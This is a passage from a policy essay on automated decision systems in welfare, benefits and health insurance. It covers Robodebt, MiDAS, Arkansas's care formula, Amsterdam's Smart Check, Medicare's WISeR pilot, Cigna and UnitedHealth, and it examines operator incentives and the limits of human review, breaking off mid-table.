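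To compare yearly income with fortnightly figures, the software divided it by 26, a method called income averaging. For example, a woman might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claim nothing, then lose her job and lawfully claim benefit for the other half. She has earned $13,000, so averaging assigns her $500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She therefore appears to have hidden $500 a fortnight while on benefit.

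The size of the debt depends on the benefit rule. Suppose the full benefit is $600 a fortnight, and each dollar earned above $100 reduces it by 50 cents. A person who earned $500 in a fortnight would get $400, so the software calculates that the woman was overpaid $200 in each of 13 fortnights and owes $2,600, when she actually owes nothing. The table compares her with three other people who also earned $13,000 that year and reported it honestly.

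| Earnings and claims | Benefit correctly paid | Benefit due according to averaging | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 in all 26 fortnights, on benefit all year | $10,400 | $10,400 | None |
| $1,000 in 13 fortnights, on benefit only in the other 13 | $7,800 | $5,200 | $2,600 |
| $2,600 in 5 fortnights, on benefit all year | $12,600 | $10,400 | $2,200 |
| $1,000 in 13 fortnights, on benefit all year | $9,750 | $10,400 | None |

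Averaging gives the right result for the first person, whose earnings never change. The third person earned so much in five fortnights that the office paid her nothing for them, but averaging spreads that income over the other 21 as well, so she appears to have been overpaid. For the fourth, averaging wrongly implies that the office paid her $650 too little. These errors don't cancel out, because a scheme set up to recover overpayments bills the second and third people but sends no refund to the fourth.

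An expert witness to the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt made the same objection in The Conversation. The method assumed steady earnings all year, which is especially unlikely for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The fault could therefore have been found in the formula before anyone received a notice. People could disprove a debt if they still had their payslips, but a notice sent in 2016 might concern a café job in 2011.

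The Dutch courts had accepted the tax authority's harsh rule, but in Australia, the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that the department's income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had said so while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous decisions that rejected income averaging. Each decision settled only one person's debt, so the department could lose an appeal and go on averaging everyone else's income. The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, but the government kept it until November 2019.

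By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports, and had collected more than $750 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement that The New Daily (2023) puts at $1.2 billion. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In her preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes writes that she had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. She was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. The Commission heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. It also heard from mothers whose children had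 died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### Michigan and Arkansas

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to work more efficiently, reduce fraud and raise revenue. The program decided fraud cases by itself and searched six years of old claims. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit that it also used a form of averaging, spreading three months' earnings evenly over the weeks and treating a week with no reported income as fraud. The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024).

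MiDAS is famous for an error rate of 93%. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, this figure applies to findings that no person had reviewed. It is the share of those accusations that were false, not the share of all claims that the software got wrong, and the earlier fraud example shows how much the two rates can differ. The accusations did so much damage because the agency treated them as proven and started collecting money.

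The program wrongly accused about 40,000 people before the agency stopped using it in this way in 2015, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Claimants sued that year, alleging that the state had taken their wages and tax refunds without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's (2022) summary of their case. The state fought the case until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could receive damages, then settled for $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. Michigan Public (2022) reports that some wrongly accused people could not share in the money because eligibility depended on when the state had first taken money from them.

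Through Medicaid, Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, but in 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their diagnosis and their answers to questions about their needs. Each group had a set number of hours, and most people got fewer than 40 a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Seven recipients sued, alleging that the change had cut their care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half.

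The recipients won on procedural grounds. In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula because the state had not given proper public notice before applying it to about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state issued an emergency rule and kept using the formula. The judge held the state's human services department in contempt of court, but the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two in April 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. These rulings didn't establish how often the formula gave people too little care. To calculate an error rate, someone would have to decide how many hours of care each person needed, and the nurses' judgments differed from the formula's results on that question.

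The state could not simply return to relying on nurses' judgment, because the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told Arkansas that it would not approve a "subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The agency had a reason to want an objective tool, since two nurses may give the same patient different hours of care. But a formula that treats patients consistently can still give all of them too few hours.

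### Was it the software or the policy?

Defenders of automation can point out that neither Robodebt nor the Arkansas system used AI in the usual sense. Robodebt divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and the Arkansas system sorted people into groups. A law that restricted only machine learning would therefore have allowed both schemes, and a more accurate model would not have helped in either case.

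Robodebt and MiDAS weaken the defence of automated decisions, because people received debts or accusations without anyone judging their cases, and a more advanced program could do the same. For each case, we can ask what would have happened if the same rule had been applied without software, or if the software had applied a milder rule.

| Case | Officials apply the same rule by hand | The same software serves a milder rule |
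|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | Families still owe everything over one lapse | Repayments are small, but foreign parents still face more checks and stopped payments |
| Robodebt | The same false debts, if officials also average | No false debts, if a mismatch only leads someone to ask for payslips |
| MiDAS | Probably fewer false accusations | As many accusations, but smaller fines and a chance to answer first |
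| Arkansas | The same cuts | More hours of care, if the groups are more generous |

These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, but some are more likely to be right than others. In the Netherlands and Arkansas, the rule caused most of the harm. The Dutch model mainly affected which families were harmed and how soon their payments stopped.

In Australia, the policy and the automation are hard to separate. A computer could fetch a person's yearly income from a tax return without asking anyone, but finding out what she earned each fortnight meant contacting her or her employer. Averaging the yearly total across fortnights let the department do without the compliance officers who, as Sanders noted, used to make these checks by hand.

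The shortcut saved little compared with the sums involved. If an officer needed two hours to check each case, at $50 an hour, checking 400,000 people would have cost $40 million, or about 2% of the $1.73 billion that the scheme demanded from them. The work would have taken around 115 full-time staff over the life of the scheme. They would also have found that many of the debts did not exist, which a government counting on the money may not have wanted to hear.

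Some critics go further and say that automation removed the staff who would have noticed the fault. Michigan fits this claim best, because the state laid off many of the agency's staff as it computerised its processes, and the program then ran for nearly two years without anyone reviewing its findings. A clerk who phoned ten accused claimants and found nine of them innocent would have known within a week that something was wrong with the program.

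In Australia, tribunal members rejected the Robodebt method, and the Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, says that public servants, victims and legal experts repeatedly raised concerns. That government was describing its political opponents' scheme, but the Royal Commission's evidence about ignored advice supports its account. Dutch officials read every file before they called a parent a fraudster, and the scandal happened anyway. So keeping staff on a case protects people only if the staff can act on what they find and the rule allows them a sensible answer.

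### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

The Dutch affair left open whether a careful agency with a milder policy could use a fraud model fairly. Amsterdam tried to find out with a system called Smart Check, which helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate but did not refuse anyone. In 2025, MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the project, after the city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

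Amsterdam did most of what critics of the earlier systems had asked for. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical review. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a consultant's blog post on The Digital Speaker, says the developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect and gave it 15 factors, none of them a sensitive trait such as nationality.

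According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the investigation, the city adjusted the first version after tests showed it was biased, then dropped the project when a trial on live applications still showed some biases, including one against women. The Digital Speaker adds that the early version wrongly flagged too many migrants and men, and the later one too many Dutch nationals and women. If that is right, correcting one bias helped to create another. The investigation article, which the Rainforest Journalism Fund reposted, says that officials found the system neither fair nor effective in the pilot.

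Amsterdam's failure doesn't prove that nobody can build a fair model of this kind, or that the caseworkers who went back to choosing files by themselves are fairer. The city did find the problem early, by measuring who was being wrongly flagged during a trial in which a flag led only to an investigation, and it stopped. The register lists September 2023 as the end date, so the city took only a couple of years to abandon a system that the tax authority might have defended for longer.

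### How the Dutch check childcare claims today

Dutch benefits still depend heavily on software, and it's hard to see how they could avoid it. The benefits office expects to pay out about €22 billion in 2026 for 8.3 million benefits, including those for childcare, rent and health insurance. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament from a junior finance minister, explains how the office checks childcare claims.

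Parents must normally work, study or be on a recognised course to qualify. The office checks this as far as possible by automatically comparing claims with data from other agencies, mostly after the year ends. Staff then check by hand a selection of the claims that those data can't settle. The minister says that links to a foreign country play no part in the selection by themselves. But claims with such links are harder to confirm automatically, so they may well be left unsettled more often. The letter doesn't explain how the office chooses which unsettled claims to check.

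The office has also started to lower some payments during the year, when data from nurseries suggest that a parent is getting too much. It expects to send 5,500 to 9,000 letters about these reductions in 2026. Parents have three weeks to stop a reduction before it takes effect. In a 2024 pilot, the changes matched the final calculation for the hundred or so parents whose results the office could isolate. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

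This is an awkward case for a rule that only a person may make adverse decisions. The software proposes a cut, which goes through if the parent does nothing. But the cut is meant to prevent a much larger repayment demand a year later, and a parent who disagrees can block it without appealing, though parents who don't open the letter are less well protected.

The rule that makes repayment necessary is still in place. The minister admits that the office still makes many large demands for repayment because it pays in advance on the basis of estimates. The office planned a trial that would let families choose to receive only 80% of their estimated benefit, so that they would be less likely to owe money later. It has shelved the trial, partly because the option would be hard to build into its current systems in a way people could understand. The office has made debts easier to repay, though. Since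 June 2026, people have been able to arrange online to repay over 24 months. The tax authority used to refuse this repayment period to people it labelled as fraudsters.

Others want to stop governments from profiling claimants at all. Amnesty called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling in welfare, policing and migration. Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Sweden suspended a system for detecting benefit fraud after investigations found that it wrongly flagged marginalised groups more often. According to Gemeente.nu's *Staatscommissie wil einde aan profileren van burgers met data*, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism wants the government to halt data profiling only until it has proper safeguards. The commission suggests random checks as an alternative, because they would give everyone the same chance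 of being checked.

Random checks would catch much less fraud than the same number of checks chosen by the model. In the earlier example, the model's 5,750 flags included 800 of the 1,000 fraudulent families. Picking 5,750 families at random would include only about 58 fraudulent ones, and about 5,690 honest families would be checked instead of 4,950. But the burden would fall evenly across the population, and families that knew they had been chosen by lot would have no reason to feel accused.

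## Whether operators gain from wrong decisions

One argument for keeping these decisions with people is that operators can gain from their own mistakes, as a government does when it collects debts that nobody owes. A private company that earns a fee for refusing claims should have a stronger incentive to decide wrongly. The United States has been piloting roughly this arrangement since January 2026 in part of Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger people with disabilities.

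The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls the pilot WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. CMS chose six technology companies, one each for Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, to review more than a dozen kinds of treatment through 2031. These include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. Private insurers routinely require prior authorization, but traditional Medicare had rarely required it.

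### How a request becomes a refusal

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the steps:

1. A doctor's office sends the company a request with the patient's records, such as recent notes, scans and earlier treatments.
2. The company checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, with the help of AI. CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible.
3. If the request doesn't seem to meet the rules, a clinician has to review it. Software can't refuse a request by itself.
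4. The company should answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can send the request again as often as he likes and ask to discuss it with another clinician.

A doctor can also treat the patient without asking for approval first. The company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, so the doctor may not be paid. If the doctor treats a patient after a refusal, Medicare rejects the bill, and the doctor or patient can appeal. CMS exempts emergencies and treatments that would be dangerous to delay.

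The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ruled in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS had in effect transferred its decision-making authority to the technology companies and should have submitted the pilot to Congress first. Regional contractors still pay Medicare's bills, but they have to follow the companies' findings.

WISeR formally follows the one-sided rule described earlier, under which a machine may approve a case but only a person may refuse it. That rule protects patients less if the reviewer's employer earns money from refusals.

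### What a refusal earns

Medicare already paid other firms to check claims, on different terms.

| Who reviews | When | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Regional contractors | Before or after treatment | The cost of the reviews |
| Recovery auditors | After Medicare has paid | The overpayments they recover |
| WISeR companies | Before treatment, or before Medicare pays | The spending that their refusals avoid |

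Medicare has paid audit contractors by results in a similar way before, and critics accused them of refusing claims too aggressively, according to Morgan Lewis' *CMS Is Getting WISeR About Medicare Waste* (2025), a law firm's briefing. A WISeR company's mistake can leave a patient without treatment, whereas a recovery auditor's mistake takes money from a hospital for treatment the patient has already had.

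CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the company's fee on the average amount that Medicare spends on the treatment in that region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage and an adjustment for the quality of its work. The company earns nothing for an approval, or for a refusal that is overturned after the doctor resubmits the request or the patient appeals. CMS pays only once per patient and treatment, and the company bears the cost of reviewing every repeated request.

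CMS argues that these terms discourage wrong refusals. Whether they do depends on how many doctors persist and how much the treatment costs. Suppose a company wrongly refuses ten requests. Doctors resubmit seven, which the company approves on second review, and in the other three cases the doctor or patient gives up. Each review by a clinician costs the company $40, and it receives 20% of the savings. The figure for stimulators is the 2024 average for that group of treatments from KFF, a health policy research organisation. Apart from that figure and the 20%, the numbers are invented. The table ignores the discount and the quality adjustment.

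| | Injection | Nerve stimulator |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare's average spending | $800 | $17,200 |
| Fee for a refusal that stands | $160 | $3,440 |
| Fees for three refusals that stand | $480 | $10,320 |
| Cost of ten refusals and seven second reviews | $680 | $680 |
| Company's gain | −$200 | $9,640 |

Here the safeguards work for cheap injections, where the company would have made more money by approving all ten. They hardly matter for stimulators, because even if nine of the ten doctors persisted, the fee from the tenth case would be more than four times the cost of all the reviews.

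The 20% figure comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot and says the companies can receive up to that share. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against WISeR, puts the maximum at 25% and reports that CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". Opponents of the pilot chose that quotation, but it matches the arithmetic for expensive treatments.

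CMS has stronger tools than withholding a fee. It says it audits the companies' decisions, cuts payments to those that score badly and can remove a company from the pilot. EFF (2026) found in the released records that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%. That cut applies to everything the company earns, so it could outweigh the profit from a few wrong refusals. Removal would cost a company far more, but CMS can only remove a company for errors its audits find.

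Taking back the reviewing company's fee doesn't help the patient. Michael Edgerly, a Vietnam veteran in Washington state, couldn't walk because of back pain at the start of 2026. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the reviewing company refused his steroid injection after three weeks, and approval took another four. Under the payment rules, the company should have earned nothing from that refusal, but Edgerly still waited seven weeks in pain.

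### Late answers

Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies about their performance between January and March. Hanson's account is based on letters that the EFF obtained.

| Company and state | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
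| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | No written reply released |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start, and said they did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply released |

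Only the complaint to Virtix was about which requests a company refused. The others were about late or missing answers, and the payment terms don't explain those well, because a company earns nothing from a request it hasn't answered. A rushed start is a more likely cause. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, and according to the EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready. Innovaccer reportedly said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which a company that cared only about fees would not have chosen to do.

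The delays still did harm. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks. One request in the EFF's records went unanswered for 83 days. Ohio doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to a clinic for each spinal injection. He had to make the trip twice for one injection because he learned only on arrival that he needed approval.

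CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective plan for missing the three-day limit. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note, points out that CMS did not rule on the accuracy of the company's AI.

A strict time limit can lead to refusals. If a file lacks a scan and the third day is ending, the company can refuse, meet the deadline and perhaps earn a fee. If it waits for the scan, it is late and earns nothing. Senate Democrats who want to end the pilot claim in a Senate Finance Committee (2026) paper that companies often answer on time with a first refusal that forces the doctor to apply again.

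### Refusals and missing treatments

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to the EFF, and Virtix refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* puts the approval rate of one contractor in Washington at 47% up to 30 March. We can't tell from this low rate how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose these treatments because it thought doctors were overusing them, so a careful reviewer might refuse many requests. Requests rejected over a missing form also count as refusals, even if the doctor corrects the problem a week later.

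The best evidence on the pilot's effect is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal JAMA on 26 October 2026. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the six months after it, using more than 310 million patient records. HealthDay (2026) reports that visits for steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and visits for the other treatments in the pilot fell by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that use of services that don't need approval did not change significantly, so a general fall in treatment in those states is unlikely to explain the drop.

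Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the lost care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may also have been only delayed. If waiting for approval had postponed every procedure by one month, about 17% of the first six months' procedures would have fallen outside the study period. That is close to the drop Neprash and Barnett found, and the Washington hospitals reported extra waits of two to six weeks. Delay probably had a smaller effect than this, since some requests got a quick answer, but it could explain a good part of the drop. Data for the rest of 2026 should help distinguish delayed care from lost care, because postponed injections would eventually show up.

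Some doctors may also have stopped proposing the treatments to avoid the paperwork, which would account for part of the fall. Their patients would have no refusal to appeal.

### The waste CMS wants to stop

CMS defends the pilot on the grounds that Medicare was paying for treatments that did patients no good and sometimes hurt them. A needless operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection. Doctors gain from wrong decisions too, because traditional Medicare pays them for each service. Miranda Yaver, a critic of the pilot, accepts in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden* (2026) that paying per service can encourage doctors to order more of them. Before WISeR, reviewers examined less than 1% of claims by hand, so a doctor who gave pointless injections was unlikely to lose the money.

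Spending on the treatments in the pilot also rose, from $2.4 billion in 2019 to $12.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). But skin substitutes accounted for 83% of the 2024 total, and most of their growth came from prices, with the average cost per treatment rising from $2,300 to $21,200. Reviewing requests does not lower prices. CMS addressed prices separately by setting a national flat rate from January 2026, which it expects to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%.

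Spending on everything else in the pilot rose by only 6.6% in those five years, more slowly than Medicare's total spending on outpatient care and doctors. Most of the patients the pilot affects receive these other treatments, since 86% of those who had one of the pilot's treatments in 2024 were being treated for pain. The rise in costs is therefore a good reason to control the price of skin substitutes but a poor reason to make people with back pain wait. For the injections, CMS has to rely on its other argument, that many of them don't help, and the pilot has not yet produced evidence on that.

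### Insurers that keep what they don't spend

A private insurer gains from refusing claims even without a fee for doing so, because it keeps the money it doesn't pay out. US law limits this by making insurers spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement, or refund the difference. Within that limit, refusals still raise profits. CEPR, a think tank critical of private insurers, cites notes from a March 2022 meeting at CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. According to the notes, requiring fewer prior authorizations would cause losses "too large to move forward". That is good evidence of a financial motive, though an insurer would also lose money by dropping authorizations that had stopped only useless treatment.

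The insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx that compares the diagnosis on a bill with a list of the tests Cigna accepts for it. If they don't match, the bill goes to a company doctor, who can refuse it. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 bills this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes a bill, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

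Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It says PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, that it speeds up payment for routine tests, and that nobody loses care because the review comes after treatment. But patients whose claims are denied may still have to pay the bill. Patients sued in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna broke its promise that a doctor would judge whether care was necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead. That ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

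UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, faces a similar suit in Minnesota over a program called nH Predict. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to predict how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. These patients had Medicare Advantage plans, for which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person, so every day of care reduces what the insurer keeps. The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023, alleging that the company relied on the predictions to stop paying while patients still needed care, and that 90% of the refusals were wrong.

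UnitedHealth denies this and says it uses nH Predict as a guide for planning care and bases its decisions on Medicare's rules. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in the spring of 2026, with documents due by 29 April, according to Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*.

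The 90% is the share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth or a judge reversed, so it may not be the error rate for all refusals. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody re-examined the other 99,800, so the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere between 180 and 99,980. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which would make the true rate lower than 90%. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal.

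Government inspectors have measured wrong refusals in Medicare Advantage using both appeals and a random sample. A letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026), a Democrat from Washington state, cites a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general, which found that 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. But patients and doctors had appealed only about 1% of refusals. In 2022 the inspector general took a random sample of 250 refused requests, and reviewers found that 13% had met Medicare's rules. That error rate is much lower than the one from appeals, but it is still about one refusal in eight, and most of those patients would never have appealed.

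### Albania's AI minister

Albania's AI minister for public contracts, Diella, is the best-known attempt to use software to stop people from profiting from wrong decisions. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced it in September 2025 and said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders from the ministries.

Suppose two firms bid for a road contract, one at €10 million and the other at €12 million. Officials award up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality. The cheaper firm gets 60 points for price and the more expensive one gets 50. A bribed official can give the more expensive firm 35 points for quality and the cheaper one 20, so the more expensive firm wins by 85 to 80 and taxpayers pay €2 million more. If a program scored quality by a published rule, the official could not sell quality points at that stage.

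Even if a program chooses the winning bid, an official could still take bribes to write the conditions for bidding in one firm's favor. If bidders must have built three mountain tunnels in the past five years, and only the more expensive firm has, the program will exclude the cheaper firm before comparing prices. It will then award the contract to the wrong firm despite applying the rules correctly. Putting all tenders through one system also gives bidders more reason to bribe the people who control it.

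Diella had much less power than its title suggested. It began in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, where it helps people obtain official documents. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister. Rama said Diella would take over contract decisions in stages, and he did not list any contracts it had already awarded. The government did not explain at the time how people would check Diella's decisions.

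Albania's National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's computer systems, built Diella, a program meant to replace officials in awarding government contracts. In December 2025, the press reported that the agency's director and her deputy were under house arrest because anti-corruption prosecutors suspected them of rigging tenders. These were unproven accusations about the agency's own contracts, not about Diella's decisions. The case doesn't show that a program would award contracts worse than Albanian officials do. But if the accusations are true, the people in charge of the software had the same motive to cheat as those officials.

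### Is it the payment terms or the software?

The EFF and other critics of WISeR blame both. Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans* quotes an anonymous software engineer at one of the six companies, who says the AI does little that text-analysis programs haven't done for decades. PxDx does something even simpler. If the engineer is right, a ban on advanced AI would do little to prevent wrong medical refusals, just as it would not have stopped Robodebt.

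Software does matter in another way, because it reduces the work of refusing a bill. An insurer whose doctors needed ten minutes for each bill would probably not look for reasons to refuse a $50 test. Once a program has found the mismatch and the doctor needs only a second or two to sign, refusing becomes worth the effort. How the operator uses the program then depends on the payment terms. An insurer that gained nothing from refusals could use the same program to find treatments that patients need and haven't had.

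The payment terms seem to contribute more to wrong refusals than the software does, though the software multiplies their effect. The delays in WISeR came largely from starting the program too soon, rather than from the payment terms or the software. A clinician has to approve each refusal, which is supposed to prevent wrong ones, but she works for the company that earns the fee, and automation bias may make her less likely to disagree with the software.

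This judgment rests more on motive than on measured harm. The GAO said the pilot's effect on coverage decisions was unclear, and no published figure shows how many WISeR refusals were wrong. Pay alone may not explain the refusals either, because all six companies work under the same payment terms. If Virtix refuses far more than the others, something else must differ, such as its software, its reviewers or the doctors who apply to it.

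CMS could answer much of this with data it should already have. To calculate the fees, it needs to know which refused requests doctors resubmitted, which refusals were overturned and which ones nobody challenged. The companies are paid for refusals that stand, including any wrong ones that permanently keep a patient from getting treatment. Healthcare Dive reports that members of Congress have asked for some of these numbers, including how many decisions changed after clinicians discussed them, and have asked when CMS will release its audits.

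Appeals would not be enough, as the inspector general's reports show. CMS would need independent clinicians to judge random samples of 400 refused and 400 approved requests from each company, without knowing what the company had decided. An error rate of 13% in a sample of that size would be accurate to within about three percentage points. A careless company will wrongly approve some requests as well as wrongly refuse others. If 13% of a company's refusals are wrong but only 1% of its approvals are, it is leaning towards refusal, though unclear records could also cause some of the difference.

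To test whether the fee causes wrong refusals, CMS could pay two of the six companies a flat amount per decision for a year and change nothing else. If wrong refusals fell at those two companies but not at the other four, the fee would be the likely cause. If they stayed the same at those two, CMS would have to look at the software, the reviewers or the coverage rules. The answer will matter more if the pilot grows. A CMS planning document obtained by the EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, and patients who need those can't wait seven weeks for a second opinion.

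## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most of the limits proposed so far rely on a person reading the file before somebody loses money or care. In the Medicare pilot, for example, a clinician has to approve each refusal. How much this protects patients depends on how often reviewers notice that the software is wrong.

Suppose a program recommends refusing 10,000 benefit claims, and 5% of these refusals, or 500, are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the mistakes, they correct 150 and miss 350. Those 350 families have a refusal signed by an official, and anyone who hears their appeal will probably assume that a person has already looked into the case properly.

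Reviewers can also overturn refusals that were right. The table compares three invented teams that review the same 10,000 refusals. The hurried team overturns 30% of the wrong refusals and 1% of the correct ones. The random team overturns as many refusals as the hurried team, but without reading any. The independent team decides every file afresh, gets 90% of them right, and overrules the software whenever the two disagree.

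| | Hurried team | Random team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals overturned | 150 | 12 | 450 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 95 | 233 | 950 |
| Wrong refusals left standing | 350 | 488 | 50 |
| Share of refusals overturned | 2.5% | 2.5% | 14% |

The hurried team does far more good than the random team, but a manager could not tell them apart just from how often they overruled the software.

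### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the software raised no alert. She makes a commission error when she follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence in the file. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that training reduces the bias without removing it, and that experts are prone to both errors. Police in London, for instance, thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were.

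Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He concludes that all of them assume people can spot an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research contradicts this. Agencies usually adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

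Better software may make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a person working with a very good system may do worse than one with a mediocre system. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every fifth file will keep reading, but if she handles 50 files a day and only one in 200 is wrong, she will go four days between mistakes on average and may stop looking.

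Even an alert reviewer needs time to check a decision and information to check it against. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a bill, had no time to check anything. A lack of information is harder for outsiders to notice. If the software misreads a payslip and the reviewer sees only the income it extracted, she can check the sums, find them correct and sign the refusal. Checking Robodebt's arithmetic would not have exposed its error either, because it had divided the yearly income by 26 correctly.

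Some employers also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the software. The US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced software to speed up decisions on disability benefits, and human raters could override it. *Robo-Bureaucrats* (Bailey, 2016) cites a Wall Street Journal report that managers pressed raters to accept the automated result, and that the system flagged every override to a supervisor. Raters overrode the software in fewer than 2% of the 1.4 million ratings they made in 2014.

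The low override rate doesn't prove that the raters were failing, because software that was right 99% of the time would need few. The pressure from managers is better evidence that something was wrong. Bailey also reports that the system could not tell when veterans exaggerated their ailments, and consistently awarded more than human raters had before. The raters' reluctance to disagree therefore probably cost taxpayers money and helped some claimants. Supervisors had to deal with complaints from veterans, so an override that cut a payment was likely to cause them more trouble than one that raised it. In an office under pressure to reduce fraud, staff might instead hesitate to overturn refusals.

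### What people do with a risk score

Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested different ways of showing people a model's estimates. In March 2019 they asked 732 people in the United States, recruited online, to estimate how likely loan applicants were to default. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real borrowers and chose a figure from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. Green and Chen trained a model on past loans and randomly assigned participants to six groups, five of which saw the model's estimates.

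They gave each answer a score of 1 − (*prediction* − *outcome*)², where the outcome is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if he repaid. An estimate of 50% therefore always scores 0.75, and an estimate of 0% scores 1 if the borrower repays.

| What participants saw | Average score |
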